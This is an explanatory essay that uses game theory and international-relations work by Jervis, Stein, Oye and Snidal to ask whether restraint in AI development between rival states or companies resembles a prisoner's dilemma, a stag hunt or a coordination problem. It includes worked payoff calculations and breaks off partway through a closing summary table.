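# Coordination, Collaboration and the Stag Hunt: What Kind of Problem Is AI Restraint?

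## Before 1982: the basic games and the stag hunt between states

AI restraint means holding back, slowing or pausing the development of the most capable AI systems, as opposed to racing. A government or company could practise restraint alone, but most proposals involve at least two parties, usually the United States and China or a few rival companies, because each worries about what the others will do while it holds back. Scholars of international relations had studied cooperation between rivals with no authority above them, mostly in arms races and trade, for decades before anyone asked about AI. Much of their vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

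Suppose that Washington would stop building AI only if Beijing did, or that one company would stop only if its nearest rival did. The kind of agreement that would work depends on what each side most wants. If Washington would most like to be the only one still building, it would carry on after Beijing stopped, so an agreement needs inspectors and penalties large enough to outweigh the temptation. If Washington would rather that both stopped, and carries on only because it can't be sure of Beijing, the agreement mainly has to supply confidence that the other side will stop. The two situations look much alike from outside, because in both cases both sides race and say they would prefer not to.

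### Four payoffs and five games

The simplest model has two players, A and B, who each choose whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. A player's payoff is R (reward) if both hold back, T (temptation) if the player races while the other holds back, P (punishment) if both race, and S (sucker) if the player holds back while the other races. Higher numbers are better. In each table below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

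The prisoner's dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 5 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. Racing is better for A either way, so it is A's dominant choice, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each side would do better by breaking its promise.

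In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game or trust dilemma, R is larger than T and P is larger than S. Here R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by matching B. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and restraint fails when each side races for fear that the other will.

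Chicken has the order T > R > S > P, and takes its name from two drivers heading for each other down the middle of a road. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each wants to press on while the other yields, and the danger is that both wait for the other to yield and neither does.

The battle of the sexes needs a different pair of choices. Imagine that A and B both want a common safety test for new AI models, but each would rather it were its own:

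| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's test** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

They may disagree over whose test to adopt and end up with two incompatible ones. But once both adopt the same test, neither has any reason to switch.

Harmony is the easy case: R = 4, S = 3, T = 2, P = 1.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
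| **A races** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

In harmony, each side does best by holding back whatever the other does, so both hold back. A developer convinced that its next system would do it more harm than good would be in this position, and would stop without being asked. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) distinguishes harmony from cooperation. In harmony, the policies each side pursues for its own reasons already serve the other. Cooperation requires someone to adjust, which is necessary only where policies conflict or might conflict. Mutual restraint that came about through harmony would therefore be poor evidence that an agreement had worked.

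Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, adds a sixth possibility, deadlock, in which at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. No agreement can help there, because there is no shared gain. Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, who thought that scholars turned to the interesting games too quickly. On this view, an analyst should first check whether deadlock explains a conflict or harmony explains cooperation. The warning is useful for AI too, because calling the contest between Washington and Beijing a stag hunt assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing, and that claim needs evidence.

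The prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes need different remedies. In 1982, Arthur Stein used this difference to distinguish dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions.

### How sure each side has to be

In the stag hunt A's best choice depends on a guess about B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. On average, holding back earns A

*p*R + (1 − *p*)S

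and racing earns it

*p*T + (1 − *p*)P.

Holding back is at least as good when *p*(R − T) is at least (1 − *p*)(P − S). On the left is what A gains by holding back alongside a B that holds back, weighted by the chance of meeting one. On the right is what A loses by holding back while B races, weighted the same way. Solving for *p* gives the critical belief, the lowest probability at which restraint is A's own best choice:

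critical belief = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

For the stag hunt table above, that is (2 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)), or 2/3. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will hold back. Holding back then earns A 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, while racing earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. So A should race, even though it thinks B will probably hold back and it likes mutual restraint best.

This is how two sides can miss an outcome that both want, and it gets worse when each thinks about the other's thinking. Say that A knows for certain that B shares its preferences. A also believes, perhaps wrongly, that B gives A's restraint only an even chance. An even chance is below 2/3, so B will race, so A had better race as well. B watches A race and concludes that its doubts were justified. Nobody here is greedy and nobody has got the arithmetic wrong. (Whether real people clear such bars is something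 that experimenters have tested since about 1990.)

The same calculation gives different results in the other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* makes holding back worthwhile. In the chicken table, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that B will hold back is below one half. A government that convinces its rival of its peaceful intentions therefore encourages the rival to hold back in a stag hunt but to press on in chicken.

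### Rousseau's hunters and Jervis's states

The stag hunt comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who was imagining how people dealt with one another before settled society existed. Some men set out to catch a deer, and each understands that he must stay at his post. When a hare runs within reach of one of them, he chases and catches it without scruple, caring very little that his companions lose the deer as a result.

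Rousseau's hunter doesn't look ahead, since in Rousseau's account people of that age gave no thought even to the next day. He isn't afraid of anyone, and later readers made the story about mistrust. Oye observes that Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, used it to show why states fail to realise their common interests, while Rousseau had meant it to show that people *could* cooperate, at least for as long as a present need lasted.

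Robert Jervis's version of the stag hunt, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), centres on mistrust. In his ranking, the best outcome for a state is that everyone traps the stag, which stands for cooperation and disarmament. The second best is to chase a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, which stands for being armed while others are disarmed. The third is that everyone chases rabbits, which stands for an arms race and a high risk of war. The worst is to stay at one's post while someone else chases a rabbit.

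He chose this game because it is the extreme case. Every state is content with the status quo and prefers mutual disarmament above all, so if they arm anyway, greed can't be the explanation. The hunt can still fail because the hunters doubt one another. Another hunter might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist chasing a rabbit, or might distrust a third member of the group. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because the others then expect the speaker to leave.

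Jervis thought that states are worse off than the hunters for three reasons. A government that is satisfied today can't bind its successors. States also try to protect what they have by controlling land or supplies beyond their borders, and the British politician Arthur Balfour complained that every few years Britain had some new sphere to guard to protect the gateways of India. Finally, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, which is known as the security dilemma. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also cut off the trade of any other country with a coast.

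Jervis found a good example of this reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line to Seistan and Russia did nothing, Britain gained. If Russia built and Britain did nothing, Britain was much worse off. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and Britain had spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favoured building but, as Jervis noted, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. It therefore left out R, the payoff for mutual restraint, which is needed to tell whether the game was a stag hunt.

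### What raises and lowers the odds

Jervis next asked what makes cooperation more likely, and his answers can be expressed as changes in the critical belief. Raising S from 0 to 1, so that being the only one to hold back hurts less, lowers the critical belief from its earlier value of 2/3 to 1/2. Raising R by one point instead, or lowering either T or P by one, has the same effect.

He gave most weight to S, the payoff from being exploited. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. In the formula, S = −6 raises the critical belief to 8/9. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before they respond, so the two sides no longer have to choose simultaneously without knowing each other's choice. In Washington's debate over the hydrogen bomb, the two camps disagreed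 about whether the United States could survive falling behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People arguing about AI restraint make the same kind of estimate when they ask how bad it would be to come second.

However, a state that would suffer little from a general breakdown gives others little assurance that it will cooperate, and they may arm against it. Jervis preferred that a state lose little if others cheat but suffer heavily over time if cooperation collapses.

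T, the gain from exploiting the other side, shrinks when a lead in arms brings no usable advantage or when what it could win isn't worth having. The AI counterpart is the first-mover advantage, which is what a state or company gains by reaching a decisive AI capability before its rival. T also determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Cutting T from 5 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma table changes the order to R > T > P > S, a stag hunt with a critical belief of 1/2. Raising S from 0 to 0.9 in the original table leaves racing dominant. Protection against being cheated therefore helps a great deal in a stag hunt, but it does nothing for a one-off prisoner's dilemma until it raises S above P, which turns the game into chicken.

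The remaining way to change the payoffs is to make mutual racing worse, which is tricky. Jervis warned that if P becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game becomes chicken, and the side that can credibly threaten to wreck everything can extort concessions. He cited de Gaulle's successful threats to break up the Common Market. Jervis is right if T still exceeds R, as in the prisoner's dilemma table, which becomes chicken when P is −1. But in the stag hunt table, setting P to −1 makes holding back the best choice whatever the other side does, so the game becomes harmony. The claim that an AI race would end in disaster for everyone therefore doesn't determine which game it is. That also depends on whether racing alone would be safe and profitable.

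Cooperation depends on *p*, the expectation that the other side will hold back, as well as on the payoffs. Inspection raises *p* for a country whose rival is complying. Jervis conceded that inspection can't guarantee the rival will stay peaceful, but it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. Splitting one big bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, since each side sees how the other behaved last time and risks little on the next step.

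All of this takes the security dilemma as given. Jervis then asked when it operates at all. He concluded that it depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Where defence has the advantage, a state can make itself more secure while making its neighbour only slightly less so. Where the weapons can be told apart, a peaceful state can arm itself in a way that an aggressor wouldn't, so peaceful states can recognise one another, get warning of attack, and agree to ban offensive weapons.

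Jervis combined the two conditions to get four worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Europe before 1914 resembled this world, largely because decision makers didn't realise that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. If they had known, he argued, the armies would have rushed for their own trenches. In the safest world, defence has the advantage and looks different from attack. His nuclear example was two powers that rely on submarine-launched missiles. These missiles aren't suited to hunting other submarines, so one side can add to its force without the other having to respond. Where attack has the advantage but is recognisable, a peaceful state can at least behave differently from an aggressor and wait for warning. He thought most of history fell into the remaining world, where weapons look alike but defending is easier.

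States have occasionally negotiated agreements along these lines to become safer. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left each side weaker in the other's home waters. Such agreements have been rare, and Jervis admitted that this may be because offensive weapons are so hard to distinguish from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. In 1940, for example, Germany used tanks to attack through France, but France might have stopped the attack if it had used its own tanks properly.

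Jervis himself raised a more serious worry, that a government that has learned to see its rivals as frightened may mistake an aggressor for a frightened state. The British, with the origins of the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Reassurance is the right policy in a stag hunt, but Jervis's theory offers no sure way to tell from a rival's conduct whether one is in a stag hunt, especially when the rival's weapons for attack and defence look the same.

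### Playing more than once

Rational players won't cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but they may if it is repeated with no fixed end. Jervis remarked that the repeated game can be analysed much like a stag hunt, and calculating the payoffs confirms this.

Let *d* be what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Impatience lowers *d*, and so does any chance that there will be no next round. Take *d* = 0.8 and the prisoner's dilemma table, and suppose that B follows a simple rule: hold back until A races, then race for ever after. If A follows the same rule, both get 3 in every round, worth 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 in all. If A races from the start, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 9. The threat of future retaliation has made restraint pay. In general it pays when

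*d* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

which in this example is 1/2.

Two players who always race get a total of 5 each. A player who follows the rule against an opponent who always races gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, worth 4 in total. The four totals define a new game in which each player chooses between the rule and permanent racing, with R = 15, T = 9, P = 5 and S = 4. This game is a stag hunt, and its critical belief is (5 − 4) / ((15 − 9) + (5 − 4)), or 1/7. Permanent racing remains an equilibrium, so the players still need some trust, but a one-in-seven chance that the other side is following the rule is enough.

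Robert Axelrod popularized a milder rule, tit-for-tat, in which a player repeats the other player's previous move. Oye, who draws on his work, sets out when such reciprocity can be expected to hold. The parties must expect to go on dealing with each other, and they must care about the future, which a political leader in a final term may not. They must be able to tell cheating from compliance, which is hard. The Soviet Union and the United States, for example, had markedly different ideas of what would count as a breach of détente. The parties must also be able to respond in kind, but arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own.

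Repetition can do harm in chicken, because a driver who expects to meet the same opponent again may refuse to swerve today to earn a reputation for never swerving. Oye thinks a credible policy of reciprocity can offset this, since a driver who refuses to swerve now can then expect collisions in later games.

His most restrictive condition is that one round must not change the payoffs of the next. Yearly decisions about military budgets roughly satisfy it, but a surprise attack does not when attack has the advantage, because it changes what both sides can do afterwards. The situation is then close to a game played once. Much of the later argument about AI is about which of these cases a race to a decisive capability resembles. Increasing T from 5 to 50 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to represent a very large first-mover advantage, raises the threshold for *d* from 1/2 to 47/49, about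 0.96. If getting there first also ended the contest, the loser would have no later round in which to retaliate.

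## 1982 to 1985: Stein and Snidal on two kinds of problem and two kinds of regime

In the early 1980s scholars of international relations were arguing about regimes, which are the rules, norms and procedures by which states govern their conduct on an issue. Some saw a regime wherever states behaved in a regular way. Others used the word to mean little more than the charter of an international organisation. Arthur Stein, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the word was worth keeping only if it meant something in between. He set out his account in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) and reprinted it, with slight changes, in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990).

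Stein wanted to explain why regimes existed at all. Realists held that states can rely only on themselves, and expected international institutions to make no difference. Liberals compared world politics to a market, and expected self-interested states to strike good bargains without institutions. Stein pointed out that both schools assumed states were self-interested, and that neither could explain why governments had spent more than a century building institutions. He kept that assumption and asked when self-interest would lead a government to stop deciding alone.

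By Stein's definition, a regime exists when states' regular behaviour comes from joint decisions rather than independent ones. An arms race isn't a regime, because each side decides for itself, even though it responds to the other's purchases. A treaty that lets both sides build more weapons within limits can be one, and Stein noted that most arms control agreements had been of this sort. The United Nations is an organisation but not a regime, because membership alone doesn't constrain members' later choices. Similarly, two AI companies that each delayed a model because of their own safety results would have behaved alike without any regime between them.

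### When states can go on deciding alone

Governments often have no reason to decide jointly. Harmony is the clearest case. Stein's examples are barter and some kinds of foreign aid, such as disaster relief.

A regime also will not arise where independent choices give one side its favourite outcome and leave the other with a poor one. His example is a voluntary export restraint, in which one country limits its own sales of some product to another. The satisfied side has no reason to give up its freedom, and the aggrieved side would only do worse by giving up its own. Similarly, if one AI developer leads comfortably and wants the race to continue, while a developer behind it would welcome a pause, the leader gains nothing by signing an agreement.

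States have a reason to decide jointly when independent choices lead, or could easily lead, to an outcome they all want to avoid. Stein divided these situations into dilemmas of common interests and dilemmas of common aversions.

### Common interests

A dilemma of common interests arises when independent decisions lead to an equilibrium that every party likes less than some other possible outcome. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, both sides race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

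Stein's main economic example was the trade rules that governments negotiated after 1945. All countries would have been richer with open trade, but any one of them could gain for a while by putting up barriers. Most of them put up barriers in the 1930s, and all of them lost as a result.

Political theorists had already used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why people form governments. Each person would like to take advantage of everyone else's good behaviour, so they agree to let a state coerce them all. Stein observed that this curbs anarchy only within states, because nobody coerces the states themselves. The distinction matters for AI because a government can force its own companies to respect a limit that they wouldn't respect if they had only promised to, but no higher authority can force Washington or Beijing to respect one.

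He also pointed out that only the players share the common interest. The rest of society is content when two guilty prisoners both confess, and consumers are better off when companies break a price-fixing agreement. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would have the same form, so outsiders would need a reason to welcome it, such as a danger the race poses to them.

Stein classified the tragedy of the commons, in which herders sharing a pasture add animals until the grass is gone, as a prisoner's dilemma, even though ruin looks like the outcome they all most want to avoid. In his ranking, each herder would most like to be the only one grazing, then for everyone to show restraint, then for everyone to graze freely, even if that ruins the pasture. The worst outcome is to hold back while others don't. A government could likewise believe that an unrestrained AI race would end very badly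 and still think it worse to be the only one that stopped.

A dilemma of common interests can arise when only one party is tempted to race. Suppose A has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and B has those of the stag hunt table. A races whatever B does, and B, expecting this, races too. A then gets 1 and B gets 2, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 and 4. Stein argued in a footnote that only the party with a dominant choice has to give up its freedom here, so the rules are likely to be lopsided, with obligations for A and assurances for B. Many arguments about AI assume that Washington and Beijing have the same kind of payoffs. If one is tempted to race and the other would race only out of fear, asking both for identical promises may be a mistake.

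### Common aversions

In a dilemma of common aversions, each party's best choice depends on what the others do, the parties don't all prefer the same outcome, and there is at least one outcome they all want to avoid. With two parties and two choices each, there are two equilibria, and the parties risk reaching neither.

Sometimes the parties don't much care which equilibrium they reach, as with drivers who will keep left or right so long as everyone does the same. The problem is harder when each party has a different favourite. Stein imagined two cars arriving at a crossing at the same moment. Both drivers want to avoid a crash or a standoff, but each would rather go first. A rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens would settle it, but the Cadillac driver would always go first. Stein called this "coordination for the powerful". A rule that the car on the right goes first would let each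 driver win some of the time.

The two rival safety tests in the battle of the sexes table pose the same problem. Stein's real cases included the common railway gauge in Western Europe and the use of English in air traffic control. International rules require every control centre to have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who don't know the local language. The rule constrains people only where a mismatch could cause an accident, so a French pilot who never leaves French airspace can use French, and a Mexican pilot may speak Spanish to controllers in Madrid.

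### Why a convention holds and a promise to hold back may not

Coordination is the remedy for dilemmas of common aversions, and collaboration for dilemmas of common interests. The remedies differ because a party gets something different by breaking the rule in each case.

Suppose A and B have settled on A's safety test, which gives A 3 and B 2. If B goes back to its own test while A keeps to the agreement, B gets 0. Stein called such a regime self-enforcing, and he used the term strictly. The side that breaks the agreement must lose immediately, even if no one reacts. The economist Lester Telser had used the term more loosely, for any arrangement that people keep because they would lose more later by cheating than they would gain now. A repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the threat of future racing deters both sides from racing is self-enforcing in Telser's sense but not in Stein's, because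 a side that races against a restrained opponent gets 5 that round instead of 3.

Stein also wrote that a party that departs from a convention hurts only itself, which isn't quite right. When B switches tests, A's payoff falls from 3 to 0. If it didn't, B's threat to switch would have no force. B can announce that it will switch unless A adopts B's test, and may even switch for a while, though this hurts B too, to push A to the other equilibrium. This is why Stein expected departures from conventions to be public. Nobody gains by secretly using the wrong railway gauge, whereas a party that cheats on an agreement to hold back gains most if no one notices.

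A collaboration regime therefore has to be more formal. The agreement must define what counts as cooperating and cheating, and each party must be confident that it would spot the other's cheating at once. Stein's examples were the treaties from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included verification procedures, and the International Coffee Agreement, which divided up the world coffee market and had extensive enforcement provisions.

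A side that breaks mutual restraint in the prisoner's dilemma gains 5 − 3 = 2. A penalty deters it only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 4. Poorer inspection therefore requires harsher punishment, which sovereign states find hard to impose on one another.

If a side that races against a restrained opponent always incurs a penalty of 2.5, its temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2.5. That is below the 3 for mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The critical belief is then 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 2/3. Even an agreement with reliable penalties can therefore leave the parties needing to trust each other. Only a penalty on every racer, whatever the others do, would remove that need.

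Stein doubted that repetition could take the place of penalties, for two reasons. Cooperation through repetition requires play without a fixed end, and he thought governments must treat international politics as finite because states can disappear. He also thought the stakes were usually so high that fear of exploitation would prevent cooperation. The argument about disappearance is weaker, because a risk of destruction makes the future count for less but doesn't create a known last round. If a state faces a 10 percent chance each round that there will be no next one, the future still counts for up to 0.9 as much as the present, well above the 1/2 that restraint needs in this example. The argument about stakes is stronger, since a larger temptation raises that threshold.

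Either coordination or collaboration can resolve chicken. In the chicken table, the parties could agree that B yields. B would then get 1, but 0 by pressing on, so the agreement is self-enforcing. Or they could agree that both hold back and take 3 each, the second-best outcome for both. But either could then get 4 by breaking the agreement, so they would need collaboration. Stein's example of this was no-fault insurance agreements.

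### When the problem itself changes

Radio frequencies show that states can move from one kind of problem to the other. International meetings had set aside parts of the spectrum for particular uses, and countries then took whatever frequencies were free and registered them. Most states could live with first come, first served as long as there was room. As the number of states grew, the newer ones found the band crowded. Stein wrote that for some of them, being kept off the air had become worse than two stations jamming each other, so they would rather broadcast over another station in the hope that it gave up. They began to demand planned allocation.

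These states had swapped the two lowest chicken payoffs, so being shut out was now worth 0 and jamming 1. If 3 stands for an agreed division of the airwaves, the payoffs now have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, and a convention no longer holds by itself. An AI race could shift in the same way without any change in the technology, if a government came to think that losing the race was worse than the disaster that might follow if nobody stopped.

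### Where the stag hunt belongs

Stein discussed the stag hunt under its other name, the assurance game, and put it among the situations where states can go on deciding alone, without a regime. Both sides like the same outcome best, and he argued that if each knows this, each will expect the other to choose it and they will reach it. He recognized a second equilibrium, in which both race, but thought that knowing each other's preferences would keep states out of it. A cautious government that considers only the worst case will race, because racing guarantees it at least 2 while holding back might bring 0, and two such governments end up with 2 each instead of 4.

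His example was the extradition of criminals. From the early nineteenth century, states passed laws listing the offences for which they would hand over a fugitive. Some were satisfied with an assurance that the other state would do the same. Others wanted a treaty, because they feared that politics might interfere with a request. Stein stressed that these treaties provide only assurances, though in a footnote already present in the 1982 article he allowed that one might call them "assurance regimes". He therefore thought that a stag hunt does not need a regime, but that states may sometimes want a way to tell each other what they intend.

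That answer is too optimistic. As in the earlier calculation, A can be certain of what B wants and still race because it doubts that B trusts it. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Stein cites, classed the good outcome as one that parties can't reach by acting separately, although he too expected them to converge on it.

The other concerns how much a state loses when its partner fails to cooperate. A state that hands over a fugitive and later gets no help in return is hardly worse off than if neither state had extradited anyone. Suppose that holding back alone is worth 1.9 instead of 0, with the other stag hunt payoffs unchanged. The critical belief is then 0.1 / 1.1 = 1/11, so almost any sign of goodwill is enough to justify holding back. When holding back alone is worth −6, as for Jervis's starving hunter, the critical belief is 8/9. Extradition is an easy stag hunt, and its success is little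 evidence that states would cooperate in a hard one. A government that expected to lose its independence if it came second in AI would be in a hard one.

In such a case an agreement might well need inspectors, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma, but here their purpose would be to convince each government that the other was holding back. Once both were convinced, penalties would add little, because neither would gain by racing.

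The contrast between collaboration and coordination is therefore different from the contrast between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Stein's harder coordination cases involve disagreement about which outcome is best, such as whose test or which car goes first. In his easy ones, such as which side of the road to drive on, two outcomes are equally good and the parties need a way to pick one. In a stag hunt, both sides know which single outcome is best, but neither knows whether the other will go through with it.

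A stag hunt is easy to confuse with a choice between two rival tests, because nobody gains by leaving a good outcome in either. Mutual restraint in a stag hunt even enforces itself in Stein's strict sense, because a side that breaks it drops from 4 to 3 immediately, whatever the other does next. But the obstacles to reaching a good outcome are different. With two rival tests, each side is tempted to hold out for its own. In a stag hunt, both sides prefer the same outcome, but each may hesitate to hold back because racing is safe and restraint isn't. So even if the AI race is a stag hunt, it doesn't follow that it needs only a convention like the railway gauge, which solves the first kind of problem.

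Elsewhere in the book Stein argues that misjudging a rival's preferences affects the outcome only in the narrow range of circumstances where a government's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. In those circumstances, misjudgment can produce either conflict or cooperation that better knowledge would have prevented. A stag hunt falls in that range, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a government races whether or not it reads its rival correctly.

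### Governments that want to win

All of this assumes that each government cares about its own result. Stein also considered governments that care about the margin between their own result and their rival's. In the prisoner's dilemma, that margin is 3 − 3 = 0 under mutual restraint and 1 − 1 = 0 under mutual racing. Both sides still race, but neither regrets it, so they have no reason to create a regime. Stein concluded that pure competitors have no common interests and no common aversions.

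After the same subtraction, the game is no longer a stag hunt. Racing alone becomes worth 3, holding back alone −3, and the two matching outcomes 0 each, so racing is best whatever the rival does. Weaker rivalry can have the same effect. If a government subtracts only a fraction *w* of the rival's payoff, mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4*w*, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets 0. Once *w* passes 1/4, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

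In 1982 Stein took the usual view that arms races were prisoner's dilemmas. By 1990, in *Why Nations Cooperate*, he argued instead that competition for relative position drives them, and that negotiation can resolve an arms race only when a state is willing to accept a somewhat inferior position. That would be discouraging for AI restraint if both governments mainly wanted to be ahead.

### How regimes last and how they break down

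Stein argued that regimes last as long as the interests that produced them, and that those interests depend on such things as power, technology, knowledge and domestic politics. He thought a shift in power brings down a regime only if it changes what states want, which might explain why some shifts had ended regimes and others hadn't.

His best example of new knowledge changing interests is quarantine. As late as the middle of the nineteenth century, no one could say with authority how epidemics spread, so governments set their own rules and used them against foreign competitors in the name of public health. Then scientists identified the microbe that causes cholera and found that mosquitoes carry yellow fever and rat fleas carry plague. These discoveries gave governments a basis for international rules without any change in the balance of power. The parallel for AI would be strong enough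 evidence about a dangerous system to convince both Washington and Beijing, though the evidence behind quarantine rules took decades of medical research.

Regimes can also outlast the interests behind them. Governments don't constantly reassess their position, and when circumstances change, they may keep an institution in case the change is temporary, because rebuilding it would be harder than keeping it. Some stick with a regime to protect their reputation. Stein added that governments that work together may start to weigh each other's interests along with their own. He thought this was most likely in collaboration regimes, where each side has to trust the other not to cheat, and where one country's leaders may come to want the other's to stay in office. He gave no example of this happening.

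The theory gives so many reasons for regimes to persist that it is hard to test, because it fits both regimes that collapse when interests change and regimes that survive. Haggard and Simmons (1987), in *Theories of International Regimes*, complained that little research had yet examined whether regimes changed what states did. They also thought that the revival of game theory had led scholars back to treating each state as a single rational actor and away from domestic politics. Stein accepted that domestic interests help shape a state's preferences, but his games take those preferences as given.

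Haggard and Simmons reported that most studies measured a regime's strength by how well states obeyed it when their short-term interests pulled the other way. This measure works for collaboration but hardly applies to coordination, where obeying a settled convention is already in a state's short-term interest. Nearly perfect compliance with air traffic rules is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with limits on AI.

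### Snidal's comparison

Duncan Snidal of the University of Chicago developed many of Stein's points further. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) objected that scholars treated the prisoner's dilemma as if it were the only problem of collective action. He compared it with the coordination game, going beyond two players with two choices to vary the number of strategies, repetitions and players, and the distribution of power among the players. He concluded that the two games have different implications for how institutionalised and stable a regime is, how easily it adapts and what a dominant state does in it.

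**More strategies.** Let each side choose any degree of restraint from 0 to 1. If A chooses *x* and B chooses *y*, let A's payoff be

1 + 4*y* − *x* − *xy*,

which gives the four prisoner's dilemma payoffs when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. If both hold back halfway, each gets 2.25. If A then trims its restraint to 0.4, it gets 2.4. Cheating now comes in small amounts, so an agreement has to fix how much restraint is enough, and inspectors have to notice slight shortfalls. The parties also have terms to argue about. If A holds back halfway and B holds back fully, A gets 4 and B gets 1.5, and both prefer this to the 1 that they get from mutual racing. In the coordination game, extra strategies make compromise possible. If the parties can adopt a test halfway between A's and B's, each gets 2.5. Every test in between is also an equilibrium, so they have more to haggle over but still nothing to police.

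Repetition can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma because a cheater risks losing future cooperation. In a coordination game, it makes the first choice matter more. Suppose that a payoff next round is worth 0.8 of the same payoff now, and that the parties will keep whichever test they adopt. Accepting A's test at once is worth 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 to B. If B could get its own test by refusing for one round, it would get nothing in that round and 3 in each later one, worth 0.8 × 15 = 12 in all. If a payoff next round is worth 0.95 of the same payoff now, B would gain by holding out for as many as seven rounds, if it eventually won. So the patience that helps two rivals keep a promise also makes them more willing to hold out for their own standard. Taking turns solves this at a road crossing, but it isn't practical for standards that are hard to change, such as a country's railway gauge.

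Suppose there are ten states, and each one that holds back loses 2 but gives 0.5 to every state, including itself. If all hold back, each gets 3. If one races, it gets 4.5 and the others get 2.5. The others could punish it by racing too, but then everyone would get 0. They will probably put up with it, which gives a second state reason to try. Once six are racing, the four still holding back get 0, the same as if everyone raced. Large groups in this position need an organised way to identify and penalise a cheat without giving up the whole arrangement.

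Larger numbers have the opposite effect on a settled convention. Suppose each of the ten states gets 1 for every other state that uses the same safety test. If nine use one test, the tenth gets 9 by joining them, so it would stay out only if using a different test alone were worth more than 9 to it. *Coordination in large numbers*, a later computer simulation of international negotiations, likewise found that large numbers of simulated states reached a common solution more easily, contrary to the usual theory of collective goods.

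Such stability is a drawback when the convention goes out of date. Suppose all ten states use an old test, and a new one is worth an extra 5 to each user. If they all switched, each would get 14 instead of 9, but a state that switches alone gets only 5. A state gains by switching only if at least three others have switched too. With exactly three, it gets 3 + 5 = 8 from the new test and 6 from the old. Everyone wants the same change but nobody wants to go first, so leaving a bad convention is itself a stag hunt, with ten hunters instead of two. An AI race would be stuck in the same way if every participant disliked it but none dared to be the only one to leave.

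In the ten-state example, a state so large that it gained 2.5 from its own restraint and gave up only 2 would hold back whatever the others did, and the others would benefit without having to hold back themselves. If the large state also punished cheats, it would bear that burden too. In coordination, the leader gains by leading. If A is big enough to commit itself publicly to its own test, B gets 2 by following and 0 by refusing, so A gets 3 without threatening anyone. Smaller states may resent this, as the newer broadcasters resented a system that favoured those who had arrived early. Stein added that great powers can also change what smaller ones want, as the United States did in Western Europe after the Second World War through rewards and pressure.

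A collaboration regime therefore needs continual monitoring, and it can fail as soon as the gains from cheating rise or inspection gets worse. A convention needs little more than publicity, but it's hard to replace even when it serves everyone badly. Snidal meant the coordination game to supplement the prisoner's dilemma, not replace it. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) described the literature of this period as holding that cooperation is harder in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, and objected that states have to bargain over every agreement before they can enforce it.

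The stag hunt and chicken have rows of their own in the table below, since neither fits neatly under one of Stein's two remedies.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the regime has to provide | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
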